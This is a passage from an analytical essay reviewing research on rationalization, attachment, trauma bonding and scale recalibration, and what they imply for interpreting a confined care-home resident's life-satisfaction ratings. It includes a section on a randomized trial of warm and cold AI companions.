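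Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a result like this in 1983. The effect was very large, at 2.40 standard deviations, but each group had only ten people. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues based a much larger experiment on theirs in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). Thirty-nine labs in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them.

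Most of the labs used a rise in tuition fees as the topic and told students that a university committee would use their arguments to decide on it. Researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. In the high-choice group, an experimenter reminded students that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form before they wrote an essay in favour of the rise. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told students to begin the same essay. A third group also heard that they could refuse, but wrote a neutral essay about other topics the university should look into. Most students had given their opinion on fees at least a week earlier.

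| Average answer | High choice, for the rise | Low choice, for the rise | High choice, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students in the high-choice group feel about two points freer to decline, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. The estimated effect on support was −0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The average effects in earlier meta-analyses of the method were 0.51 and 0.81.

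Students who had argued for the policy did support it more than students who had written the neutral essay, by 0.46 points or 0.26 standard deviations, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. So people can come to favour something more after being told to argue for it. This brings the effect closer to the resident's situation than the classic theory allowed. The effect was small, though, and the average student who had argued for the policy still rated it below 3 out of 9.

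Dissonance might not explain even this small change. Perhaps students persuaded themselves by spending several minutes thinking of good arguments for higher fees, something they had rarely been asked to do. Vaidis and colleagues report that students felt more uncomfortable and conflicted when writing for the policy than when writing the neutral essay, as dissonance theory predicts. But in the high-choice group, students who felt more conflicted ended up supporting the policy less. If discomfort drove the change, the opposite seems more likely. This is only a correlation, though, and the strongest opponents of the policy probably felt the most conflicted and were also the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the experiment to study feelings, and they are cautious about interpreting this result.

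### Critics of the replication

Three groups of psychologists published commentaries, and several members of the original team replied to them in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024).

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the low-choice group did not feel unfree. They rated how free they felt at 4.44 on average, close to the middle of the scale, so they may also have felt responsible for their essays and changed their minds for the same reason as the students given more choice. Pauer, Linner and Erb suggested that students might feel freer now than in the past because consent forms tell them they can stop at any time, and because they are used to giving consent in everyday life, such as when they accept cookies on a website. They also reanalysed the data and found that among students who wrote in favour of the policy, those who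 felt freer changed their opinions more.

Sleegers and colleagues replied that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and the researchers in those studies had still interpreted their results as support for the theory. They also offered other explanations for the correlation. Students with strong views might both resist changing their minds and feel less free when writing against those views, and people who generally feel in control of their lives might change their opinions more easily. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

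Some of the other objections are weaker. For example, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that a short unrelated task before the essay could have made the conflict seem less important. As Sleegers and colleagues say, people are nearly always doing something else beforehand, so an effect that a short task can remove would rarely appear in ordinary life.

In the third commentary, on what to conclude from failed replications in general, Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann noted that results of large replication projects usually vary little between labs, which makes it less plausible that local circumstances explain a failure. Sleegers and colleagues then reviewed 104 studies that used the same kind of essay task. The studies other than their own averaged about 17 people per condition, but a study would need 86 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology.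 No earlier study had that many, and none was preregistered. When samples are this small and journals publish mostly positive results, many of those results could easily be false or exaggerated.

The objection about felt choice still has some force, especially for the resident. The experiment compared students who felt quite free with students who felt somewhat free, and none of them was like a person who can't open the front door. The experiment is good evidence that a modest increase in felt freedom doesn't matter much, but weak evidence about what happens when people have no choice at all.

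*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the same replication, looks at evidence from outside the laboratory. It concludes from quasi-experimental studies of military conscription, in which circumstances outside people's control affected who had to serve, that conscription does not lead people to justify what they had to do. It also concludes, from studies that followed members of American student fraternities over time, that hazing (the unpleasant rituals that new members go through) does not predict greater solidarity with the group. Finally, it disputes the famous case of a 1950s flying-saucer group whose members supposedly became more committed after their prophecy failed. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that the group's leader recanted and the group dissolved.

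The conscription result counts against the simple idea that people generally come to like whatever others force on them. It is consistent with the classic dissonance theory, which predicts that conscripts would not come to approve of what they had to do, because they had little choice. Hazing is a better test of the classic theory, because students usually choose to join a fraternity and could leave. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dissonance as well as an experiment would, and soldiers have many reasons to dislike the army that could outweigh a small amount of rationalization.

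### Restrictions that are certain and restrictions that are not

Rationalization means coming to view a situation more favourably because one is stuck with it. Unlike classic dissonance, it does not require the person to have chosen anything. Psychologists have also found the opposite response, reactance, in which people want an option more because it is restricted. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and colleagues, participants rated a record much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

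Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. In their view, a person who is sure a restriction will apply to her accepts it because she has nothing to gain from resenting it. If she might still avoid it, she wants to keep her freedom and values it more. They noticed that most experiments on rationalization had used events that had already happened or definitely would, while participants in reactance experiments could usually get around the restriction, as when people who could not have the record as a gift could buy it in a shop.

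In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated from 1 to 7 how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

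Compared with students who read only about the experts, those who thought the law was certain had more positive attitudes to it (p = 0.04), and those who thought it was merely likely had more negative ones (p = 0.06). Both effects appeared only among students who drove often, presumably because lower speed limits would hardly affect those who rarely drove.

Students might have taken the wording as a hint about the quality of the law. If it is certain to pass, perhaps nobody objects to it, and if officials still have to vote, perhaps some of them have doubts. The second study dealt with this problem by asking 258 Americans about a ban, in either the United States or India, on using a phone while driving. The hint about quality was the same for both countries, but only the American ban would affect the participants. They rated how important using a phone while driving was to them, and how bothered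 they would be if they couldn't.

People who read that the ban was certain cared less about using a phone while driving if the ban was American than if it was Indian. People who read that the ban was only likely cared more if it was American, whether there was a reasonable chance of officials rejecting it or quite a small one. When participants read nothing about a ban, the country made no difference.

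The design is clever, but the samples are small, with about 25 people per condition in the first study and 32 in the second. Several of the p-values are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Laurin and colleagues also, unusually, report comparisons between two groups in the second study with three degrees of freedom, a quantity used to calculate the p-value, where one is usual. If one is correct and the test statistics are otherwise right, the p-value for the certain American ban against the American control group would be about 0.06, not 0.02. The comparison between the certain American ban and the certain Indian one would still be convincing, at about 0.001.

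The studies also tested only part of the theory. Laurin and colleagues varied how certain a restriction was, but not whether it was permanent or complete. And they expect some restrictions to be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize even when they are certain, such as a government announcement that the state will arrange all marriages from now on. A locked front door could well be another for someone who has lived on her own for sixty years.

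### Before and after a change takes effect

Kay, Jimenez and Jost had earlier found that people adjust to outcomes they expect but did not choose. In *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* (2002), they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans just before the 2000 US presidential election, and varied how likely it seemed that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if he was from the other party. The effect appeared only in people who cared about the outcome. The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the same fable to discuss adaptive preferences.

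This is in tension with the experiments on driving. A candidate became more attractive as his victory became more likely, but even a very likely phone ban made people want to use their phones *more*. The results may differ because an election result does not stop voters from doing something they personally do. If so, reactance is mainly a response to losing a freedom, and people might rationalize other unwelcome news well before it is certain.

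Laboratory participants only read about restrictions. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) studied real changes, using three field studies that compared people's views before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force, Ontarians viewed a smoking ban more favorably, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably once it had begun. Laurin had preregistered one of the three studies. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she concludes that polls taken before a policy starts will overestimate later opposition.

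People already expected these changes, so the increase suggests that something further happens when an expected restriction takes effect. The timing also helps distinguish rationalization from the hedonic adaptation discussed in the previous section. Adaptation takes months or years, as does discovering that a ban is less of a nuisance than one feared, so neither easily explains an immediate rise in approval. But nobody assigned these policies at random, and other things change on the day a policy starts, including what the news covers and what people feel they ought to say about it.

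The size of the shift probably varies a lot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while opinion shifted less after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage. Opinion can change over a year for many reasons besides rationalization.

### Which constraints does this apply to?

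In the classic version of dissonance, people come to favour what they did because they felt free not to do it. The largest test of this version gave it little support. There is better evidence that people raise their ratings of things they chose over attractive alternatives. There is also reasonably good evidence, though from smaller or less controlled studies, that people think better of restrictions they never chose once those restrictions are certain or in force.

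That makes rationalization most plausible when a person knows she has no alternatives. If the resident's flat has gone and no other home has a vacancy, she may decide that going out alone never mattered much to her, which would lower her standard in the rating formula. Rationalization would also fit the result in "Happily Hopeless", where only the patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied, though an explanation based on hope predicts the same result.

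But these experiments don't justify attributing the whole of a rise from 3 to 8 to rationalization. They measured opinions about fees, laws and posters, usually within minutes, rather than people's satisfaction with their lives or how they felt from day to day, and the effects were modest. The experiments were also too short to show whether someone who has spent two years behind a locked door would rationalize far more than a student who has spent five minutes on an essay, or whether the effect would wear off.

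The prediction is less clear when the resident could ask to leave but expects the staff to punish her for it. If she sees the punishment as certain and severe, leaving may seem impossible and she may rationalize staying. If she thinks she might get away with it, reactance is more likely, and she might hate the home more while telling the interviewer that she likes it. The essay experiment also suggests that a resident who has to keep telling her daughter what is good about the home might come to believe some of it, whether or not she felt free to say anything else.

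When a resident does not know she has an alternative, her belief probably matters more than the facts. Laurin and colleagues suggest that people respond to how absolute a restriction seems, so a resident who wrongly thinks she has nowhere else to go could rationalize the home just as much as one who is right. If someone then tells her that the council would pay for carers at her daughter's house, and her rating falls from 8 to 5, the 5 is not necessarily more accurate. She now knows she may be able to leave, but it is not certain, and Laurin and colleagues found that people in this situation exaggerate how much they want the freedom they might lose. It would be better to ask her again once she knows whether she can move.

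## How does attachment raise the rating of a confining situation?

Suppose the council confirms that it would pay for carers at the resident's daughter's house, and the resident says she would rather stay in the home. She now has somewhere else to go, so rationalization is a weaker explanation for her rating of 8. She may be attached to the place. Perhaps she doesn't want to give up her room, has grown close to the staff who control the door, or has made friends there. Any of these could raise her rating, but they have different implications for her welfare.

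### Attachment to what people own

People tend to value something more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested this with coffee mugs in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 77 Canadian students to three groups. Sellers received a mug and marked whether they would sell it at each of a list of prices from $0 to $9.25. Buyers had no mug and marked whether they would buy one at each price. Choosers also had no mug, and at each price they chose between a mug and that amount of cash.

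| Group | Median value of the mug |
|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 |
| Choosers | $3.12 |
| Buyers | $2.87 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or some money. But at a price of $5, the typical seller would keep the mug and the typical chooser would take the cash. Buyers and choosers valued the mug about equally, so the gap between sellers and buyers comes mostly from sellers' reluctance to part with their mugs rather than buyers' reluctance to spend money. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 other students and left the price tags on, the median values were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

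In separate markets for tokens that students could redeem for a fixed sum, buyers and sellers named similar prices and traded about as often as economic theory predicts, so a habit of haggling alone doesn't explain the gap for mugs. The gap also persisted when students traded mugs over several rounds.

Kahneman and his colleagues attribute the effect to loss aversion, meaning that people give more weight to losing something than to gaining the same thing. Carey Morewedge and colleagues proposed in 2009 that owning something is enough to make people value it more. According to Big Think, they found that buyers who already owned an identical mug would pay as much for another as sellers demanded. These buyers were not giving up their first mug, so loss aversion does not obviously explain the higher price. The review *The Endowment Effect* still treats loss aversion as the leading explanation,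 but discusses doubts about how robust the effect is in the laboratory and how much it matters outside it. Morewedge and Giblin (2015) suggest in *Explanations of the endowment effect* that the best explanation may be a bias in what people remember, which depends on how the decision is framed.

How to interpret the resident's ratings depends on why she is attached to her room. If the cause is loss aversion, her attachment should appear mainly when an interviewer asks her to compare the room with another one, because only then does she imagine giving it up. If ownership itself makes the room more appealing, her overall satisfaction could rise too. In either case, her preference for her room over the one upstairs is weak evidence that hers is better, because she might have preferred the one upstairs if the staff had put her there first.

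It's hard to generalize from mugs to homes, though. The students had owned their mugs for only a short time, and the experiment varied ownership, not familiarity, so it can't show how much living in the same room for two years would raise a person's rating of it.

### Attachment to someone with power

The resident depends on the staff to go out, and perhaps also to wash and eat. When people in that position become fond of their carers, it is usually because the carers are kind. But people sometimes become attached to someone who has power over them and treats them badly.

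The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter call this traumatic bonding. They theorize that it happens when one person has much more power than the other and abuses her intermittently. The better periods in between then bring her relief as well as pleasure, and that relief comes from the same person who frightened her.

Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested the theory by interviewing 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Fifty of the relationships had involved physical violence. The researchers measured the women's self-esteem, trauma symptoms and remaining attachment to their former partners, and measured all three again six months later. More extreme intermittent abuse and larger differences in power helped to predict all three outcomes, including lasting attachment. The three were also correlated with one another at each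 interview.

This supports the theory, but it doesn't show that intermittent abuse creates attachment. All the women had left, so the study provides little evidence about those who stayed. Missing a former partner is common after any relationship, and the study had no comparison group of women who had left non-abusive partners. The women also described the abuse and their feelings about it in the same interviews, and those who were more distressed may have remembered the relationship differently. An encyclopedia entry, *Traumatic Bonding*, concludes that nobody has studied victims' affection after leaving rigorously enough to reach definitive findings.

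The attachment might also form before the abuse starts. In interviews reported in the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims*, many women described "love-bombing", in which a new partner showers someone with affection. Some remembered such intense happiness that relationships without abuse seemed dull. The abuse that followed left women desperate to hold on to their first image of the partner. If women in abusive relationships stay attached mainly because they remember the good months, the alternation of cruelty and kindness may matter less than Dutton and Painter thought. All the women in the study reported childhood trauma, so their experience may not be typical.

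Captives' attachment to their captors is better known as "Stockholm syndrome". The name comes from a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, after which several hostages defended their captors. The standard psychiatric manuals don't list it as a diagnosis, and the evidence for it is mostly individual cases and press reports. Researchers have described apparent attachments to abusers and captors in hostage situations, trafficking, cults and child abuse, but *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* notes that there is no widely accepted theory of how they form.

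Some trauma specialists prefer the term "appeasement". A captive who smiles at her captor, agrees with him and asks about his family may be keeping him calm to make him less likely to hurt her. The term lets specialists describe her behaviour without assuming that she is fond of him, and they treat it as a sensible response to danger instead of a symptom.

Affection and appeasement can produce the same rating. Two residents of a badly run care home, where the staff are short-tempered with anyone who complains, might both rate their lives there 8. One has grown fond of a care assistant and means it sincerely. The other would privately say 3, but says 8 because the staff are nicer to residents who seem happy. Both thank the assistant and defend her when visitors criticize the home.

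A private interview would distinguish the two residents only if the second trusted the interviewer not to tell anyone. Otherwise, she would say 8 again. Appeasement also works best when it is convincing, so there may be no outward sign of it. The same resident can also both appease the assistant and feel attached to her. She might placate the assistant on Monday, when the assistant is angry, and feel real warmth towards her on Tuesday, when the assistant is kind. Her sincere rating could then depend a lot on the day, so several interviews over a few weeks would be more informative than one.

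Sincere affection for a partner does not show that the relationship is good for the person who feels it. Some of the women Dutton and Painter interviewed were attached to partners whose treatment had left them with symptoms of trauma. High ratings of those partners would have been honest but poor evidence of how the relationships had affected the women.

### Love for people and projects

In those cases, people feel affection for the person who confines or harms them. But people also come to love others they would never have met in better circumstances. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has examined how this kind of love affects people's judgments about their past.

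Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that expecting to be glad of a choice doesn't always mean you should make it. When she is deciding between working on a paper and going to a film, and realizes that she will be glad the next day if she works, it seems reasonable to conclude that she should work. But a 14-year-old girl deciding whether to conceive a child can't conclude that she should do it now just because she knows she would love the child and be glad she had him. She also knows that having a child now would make it harder to get an education, and that she would be a better mother when she is older.

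Harman argues that the mother can accept that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the past that led to her actual child. On this view, her later gladness is not a mistake caused by love warping her judgment.

According to Harman, it is a mistake to infer what the girl should want now from what she will reasonably want later. The inference relies on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which holds that a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably have it later and will be no worse placed to judge then. Harman rejects this principle because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. The girl does not yet love the child, so she lacks the reason that her older self will have.

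Beliefs may differ from preferences because their aim is always truth, so it can make sense to defer to a future self who knows at least as much. Preferences don't have a fixed aim in the same way, since the people we love change over time.

If the girl waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one too, so her gladness cannot show which choice was better. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would find the thought of a world without him unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would feel only mildly pleased at having been prudent. The worse choice would therefore produce the stronger approval, and perhaps the higher rating.

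Harman still thinks that being glad about a choice is usually good evidence that it was the better one. For example, the writer is glad the next morning *because* working was the better choice. Gladness is not good evidence when it is unreasonable or based on misleading information, when it comes from love for a particular person, or when someone cannot identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

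Her other main example is more controversial. She thinks deaf adults can reasonably be glad that nobody cured their deafness in infancy, because being deaf shaped who they are, even though a cure would have been better for them. Many deaf people would reject the claim that a cure would have been better, and Harman says her objection to Reflection for Desires does not depend on it. She also distinguishes her view from the charge that such people have adaptive preferences, or "sour grapes". She thinks a deaf person can be glad to be deaf without making any mistake about her own life.

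The philosopher R. Jay Wallace goes further in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his book on how people look back on their lives. To regret an event "all-in" is to prefer that it had been otherwise, and to affirm it is to prefer that it had not, so nobody can consistently do both. Wallace argues that attachment to a person or a project commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for that person or project to exist, which he calls the affirmation dynamic. The young mother's love for her child therefore commits her to affirming her decision to conceive, but it does not justify the decision after the fact.

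This applies only to what we affirm unconditionally. In his London Review of Books review of Wallace's *The View from Here*, Thomas Nagel quotes the example of a parent who celebrates the firefighter who saved her children but deeply regrets the carelessness that started the fire. She values the rescue only given that there was a fire, and would much rather there had been neither.

Critics doubt that the affirmation dynamic reaches as far back as Wallace thinks. He accepts that if a war brought someone's ancestors together, loving that person could commit us to affirming the war. Nagel calls this extravagant and suggests a "statute of limitations" on how much of the past our attachments oblige us to endorse. Another reviewer, writing about *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is surprised by how little Wallace does to defend the idea. To interpret ratings, we need only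 Harman's more modest claim that a person can reasonably be glad of how things went even if another choice would have been better.

### Friends in the care home

Suppose the resident wants to stay because she has made two close friends in the home. The friendships probably make her life better on any of the main theories of welfare, since she enjoys them, she wants them, and friendship is on most lists of things that are good for people. So if her rating rises because of them, at least part of the rise reflects a better life and not just a lower standard.

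But the rating would not show that moving into the home was the best choice. The table gives invented figures, from 0 to 10, for how well her life would go if she lived in each place from then on.

| Where she lives | When she first moved | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| The home | 5 | 7 |
| Her daughter's house, with carers | 8 | 6 |

The home has improved because she now has friends there, and her daughter's house has become a worse option because moving would mean losing them. On these figures, she should have gone to her daughter's house two years ago but should stay in the home now. Her wish to stay and her gladness about having come are both reasonable, but neither shows that the people who placed her there were right to do so. It would also be a mistake to move her now just because the original placement was wrong.

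Her friendships do even less to justify the locked door. She had to live in the home to meet these friends, but she could have met them there without a keypad on the door. So even if Wallace is right about the affirmation dynamic, loving her friends doesn't commit her to affirming the lock. She may also be grateful to the care assistant who sits with her when she gets upset at the door. That gratitude is like the parent's gratitude to the firefighter, because she would rather have had no reason to be upset.

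The resident may also have mixed feelings. Nagel describes a man who loses the woman he wanted to marry, builds a family with someone else, and always wishes he had married the first woman. Wallace calls this kind of conflict deep ambivalence. The resident could love her friends and still wish she had never left her flat, and a single rating from 0 to 10 would not show both feelings.

### Attachment to AI companions

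Researchers can rarely assign attachments at random, but they can with AI companions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the national population, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% completed the trial.

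The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activations at different strengths. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and acted as if it were invested in the user. The coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version. They also randomized whether people talked about personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

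After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging and likeable the model was, which the researchers treated as "liking". To measure "wanting", the researchers asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and asked at the start and end of the month whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future. They also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the trial, and combined these into scores for emotional and social health.

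| Outcome | Average difference, warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

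The warm versions lost much of their appeal over the month, while people slowly came to like the cold ones more. Yet the difference in sadness grew. Participants' sense of being understood by the models also declined, and it declined faster with the warm versions, so the growing attachment doesn't look like a deepening friendship. The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but that benefit shrank too, and the estimates are consistent with at most a very small gain in emotional or social health.

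More warmth did not always mean more attachment. Liking, sadness and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at the moderately warm version, and people reacted less well to the warmest one. Participants in the trial noticed when the model remembered them, but this had little effect on most outcomes. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, had argued that a personalized system would seem harder to replace and so strengthen the sense of a relationship.

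Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how their answers changed. About 45% came to like and want the AI more, while 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The estimate calls for some caution because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, and some people may just have been sorry that the month was ending.

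The health results compare warm AI with cold AI, so they don't show whether talking to either is better than not talking to AI at all. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had only one conversation. This comparison suggested that the political conversations had helped rather than that the personal ones had done harm, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. The results from a month of short conversations may also not apply to lonely people who talk to a companion for hours a day.

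Participants could stop whenever they liked, so the trial did not test confinement. It does show that people's liking for something and their sadness at losing it can move in opposite directions. If an interviewer asks the resident whether she would miss the home, she might say yes with feeling even though she enjoys her days there less than she did a year ago.

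## Has life improved, or has the meaning of the scale changed?

Suppose the resident rated her life 6 last year and 8 this year, although her days are no different and she feels no happier. Last year, the worst life she could imagine was one confined to her room. Since then, her neighbor has had a stroke and can no longer speak or get out of bed, and the resident now keeps the bottom of the scale for lives like her neighbor's.

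The resident's rating rose because the numbers now mean something different to her, although her life is the same. This is called scale recalibration. If an interviewer asked her whether her life was better than last year, she would say it was about the same. Someone who saw only the two ratings would probably conclude that the home had improved her life.

### Recalibration, feelings and values

Two other changes could produce the same two ratings. The resident's feelings may have improved through hedonic adaptation, in which case the higher rating reflects a real gain. Or her values may have changed. If she used to care most about going out alone and now cares most about company, she could rate the same life higher because it contains more of what now matters to her.

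Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, sees nothing puzzling in a person who has learnt to be happy without something he still values. People can also get used to something without becoming indifferent to it. *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (2007) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that breakfast stays pleasant however routine it becomes, while shaving cuts stay unpleasant. The resident may no longer count the locked door against her life when she rates it, but still feel a pang every time she reaches the door.

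Quality-of-life researchers use the term "response shift" when a person's rating of her life changes because her internal standards, her values, or her understanding of what she is rating has changed. For example, a cancer patient might come to think of "health" as including peace of mind. Ubel, Peeters and Smith argued in 2010 that researchers should drop the term because it lumps recalibration (a change in standards), which is a measurement error, together with real causes of change in quality of life, such as hedonic adaptation. If a hospital learns only that its patients' ratings rose by two points through "response shift", it cannot tell whether their quality of life improved or they just used the scale differently.

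Defenders of the term accepted that it covers several different things, but doubted that new names would help separate them. Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, saw no advantage in dropping a well-known term, though he welcomed the chance to refine it. Ubel and his colleagues seem right for the purpose of interpreting the resident's rating, because recalibration is the only one of these changes that everyone would want to correct for. Whether a change in values makes her better off depends on which theory of welfare one accepts.

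### Asking people to re-rate the past

The most direct way to look for recalibration is to ask the resident this year to rate her life as it was last year. Researchers call this the then-test. If she now gives last year an 8, recalibration explains the whole rise from 6 to 8. A 7 means it explains half the rise, and a 6 means it explains none.

The then-test works only if the resident remembers last year accurately. The colostomy patients studied by Peeters and colleagues remembered starting about five points lower than they had said at the time. The test would treat that difference as recalibration, but it could just as well be a memory error. The resident has dementia, so her memory of last year is even less reliable.

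*Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* reviews methods for detecting recalibration and recall bias, and warns that some cannot separate recalibration from other kinds of response shift. Of the three methods it considers most suitable, two are statistical and look for changes in how people's answers to different questions relate to each other. In the third, anchor recalibration, people describe what the ends of the scale mean to them and later place the old ends on the scale as they now understand it.

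Suppose the resident now gives a 5 to being confined to her room, which was her 0 last year, and her idea of the best possible life has not changed. Last year's 0 to 10 then corresponds to 5 to 10 on this year's scale, so each old point is worth half a new one. Last year's 6 becomes 5 + (6 × 0.5) = 8, which explains the whole rise. The developers of this method thought it too difficult for participants in its current form, but according to the review, a refined version is perhaps the most promising way to measure both recalibration and errors of memory.

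Another approach is to define the top of the scale for people. In 2005, Ubel and colleagues asked older Americans to rate their health from 0 to 100 and randomly varied what 100 meant. People gave lower ratings when it meant the perfect health of a 20-year-old than when it meant perfect health for someone their own age. So when a survey just says "perfect health", respondents have to decide what that means, and their interpretation may change as they get older or sicker. The experiment doesn't show how much of a patient's recovery in ratings comes from such a change, though.

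Researchers can also ask people about their current mood instead of their life as a whole. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave kidney patients on dialysis and matched healthy people handheld devices that prompted them to report their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups reported similar moods. Mood reports depend less on what a person counts as a good life, so the result is some evidence that patients' high ratings reflect real adaptation. But a patient's idea of a good mood can also change, and with it the meaning of their ratings on a mood scale.

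### Calibration questions

Recalibration is a change within one person, but people also differ from one another in how they use scales. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues propose correcting for these differences with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. A survey could, for instance, show everyone the same grey square and ask how dark it is on a scale from 0 to 10. If two people give different answers, they are probably using the numbers differently.

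The method describes each person's use of the scale with two quantities, a "shifter" and a "stretcher". In a simple version,

rating = shifter + (stretcher × state)

The shifter moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretcher sets how far apart they are. Suppose one woman has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1, so she reports every state as it is. Another woman avoids both ends of the scale and has a shifter of 3 and a stretcher of 0.5. She rates a square with a darkness of 2 as a 4, and one with a darkness of 8 as a 7. A researcher can work out her shifter and stretcher from those two answers. If both women then rate their lives 7, the first woman's state is 7 and the second's is (7 − 3) ÷ 0.5 = 8.

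In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in how people use scales, which were correlated with demographic characteristics. Such differences would not average out even in very large samples, so comparisons between groups could be misleading.

The correction depends on people using the scale for their lives roughly as they use it for the calibration questions. The researchers allow for some differences by measuring both how people use the scale in general and how they use it for particular aspects of well-being. But a woman who rates grey squares carefully and moderately may still be effusive about her daughter. One reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Another evaluation is planned after the release of a revised version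 with data from a different American panel. To detect recalibration over time, researchers would also need to ask the same people the same calibration questions every year.

People who use numbers in the same way may still be answering different questions. In a survey by Benjamin and colleagues on what happiness data mean, women and unemployed people came closer than others to rating only the present. In a second survey, young people and people on low incomes came closer to doing so. An unemployed man might therefore give a lower rating than a man with a job partly because he gives less weight to good years in his past. These differences were much smaller when people were asked specifically about their happiness yesterday, so better wording can solve some of the problem.

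### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of another person's situation, which all respondents rate on the same scale as their own. Suppose a survey asks the resident and a friend who still lives in her own flat to rate their own lives and the lives of three imaginary women.

| Whose life | Resident's rating | Friend's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 8 | 6 |
| Ann, who goes out whenever she likes | 10 | 8 |
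| Beth, who goes out only with a member of staff | 9 | 5 |
| Carol, who hardly ever leaves her room | 6 | 2 |

The resident rates her own life two points higher than her friend rates hers, but she places it between Carol's and Beth's, while her friend places hers between Beth's and Ann's. Including ties, there are seven possible positions, from below Carol (1) to above Ann (7), so the resident is in position 3 and her friend is in position 5. If the vignettes work, the friend is better off despite her lower rating.

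The same vignettes can detect a change over time. Suppose that last year the resident rated her own life 6, Carol's 4, Beth's 7 and Ann's 9. She now rates her own life, Carol's and Beth's two points higher, so her rating is still between theirs. That suggests her life hasn't changed much relative to theirs.

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues reported on surveys that asked people how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. People in China claimed more say than people in Mexico, who had recently voted out their ruling party. But around 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a man in a vignette who could not vote and suffered in silence. Without the vignettes, the Chinese respondents' answers would have suggested that they were content with their political influence.

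The method assumes that people rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard (response consistency) and that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way (vignette equivalence).

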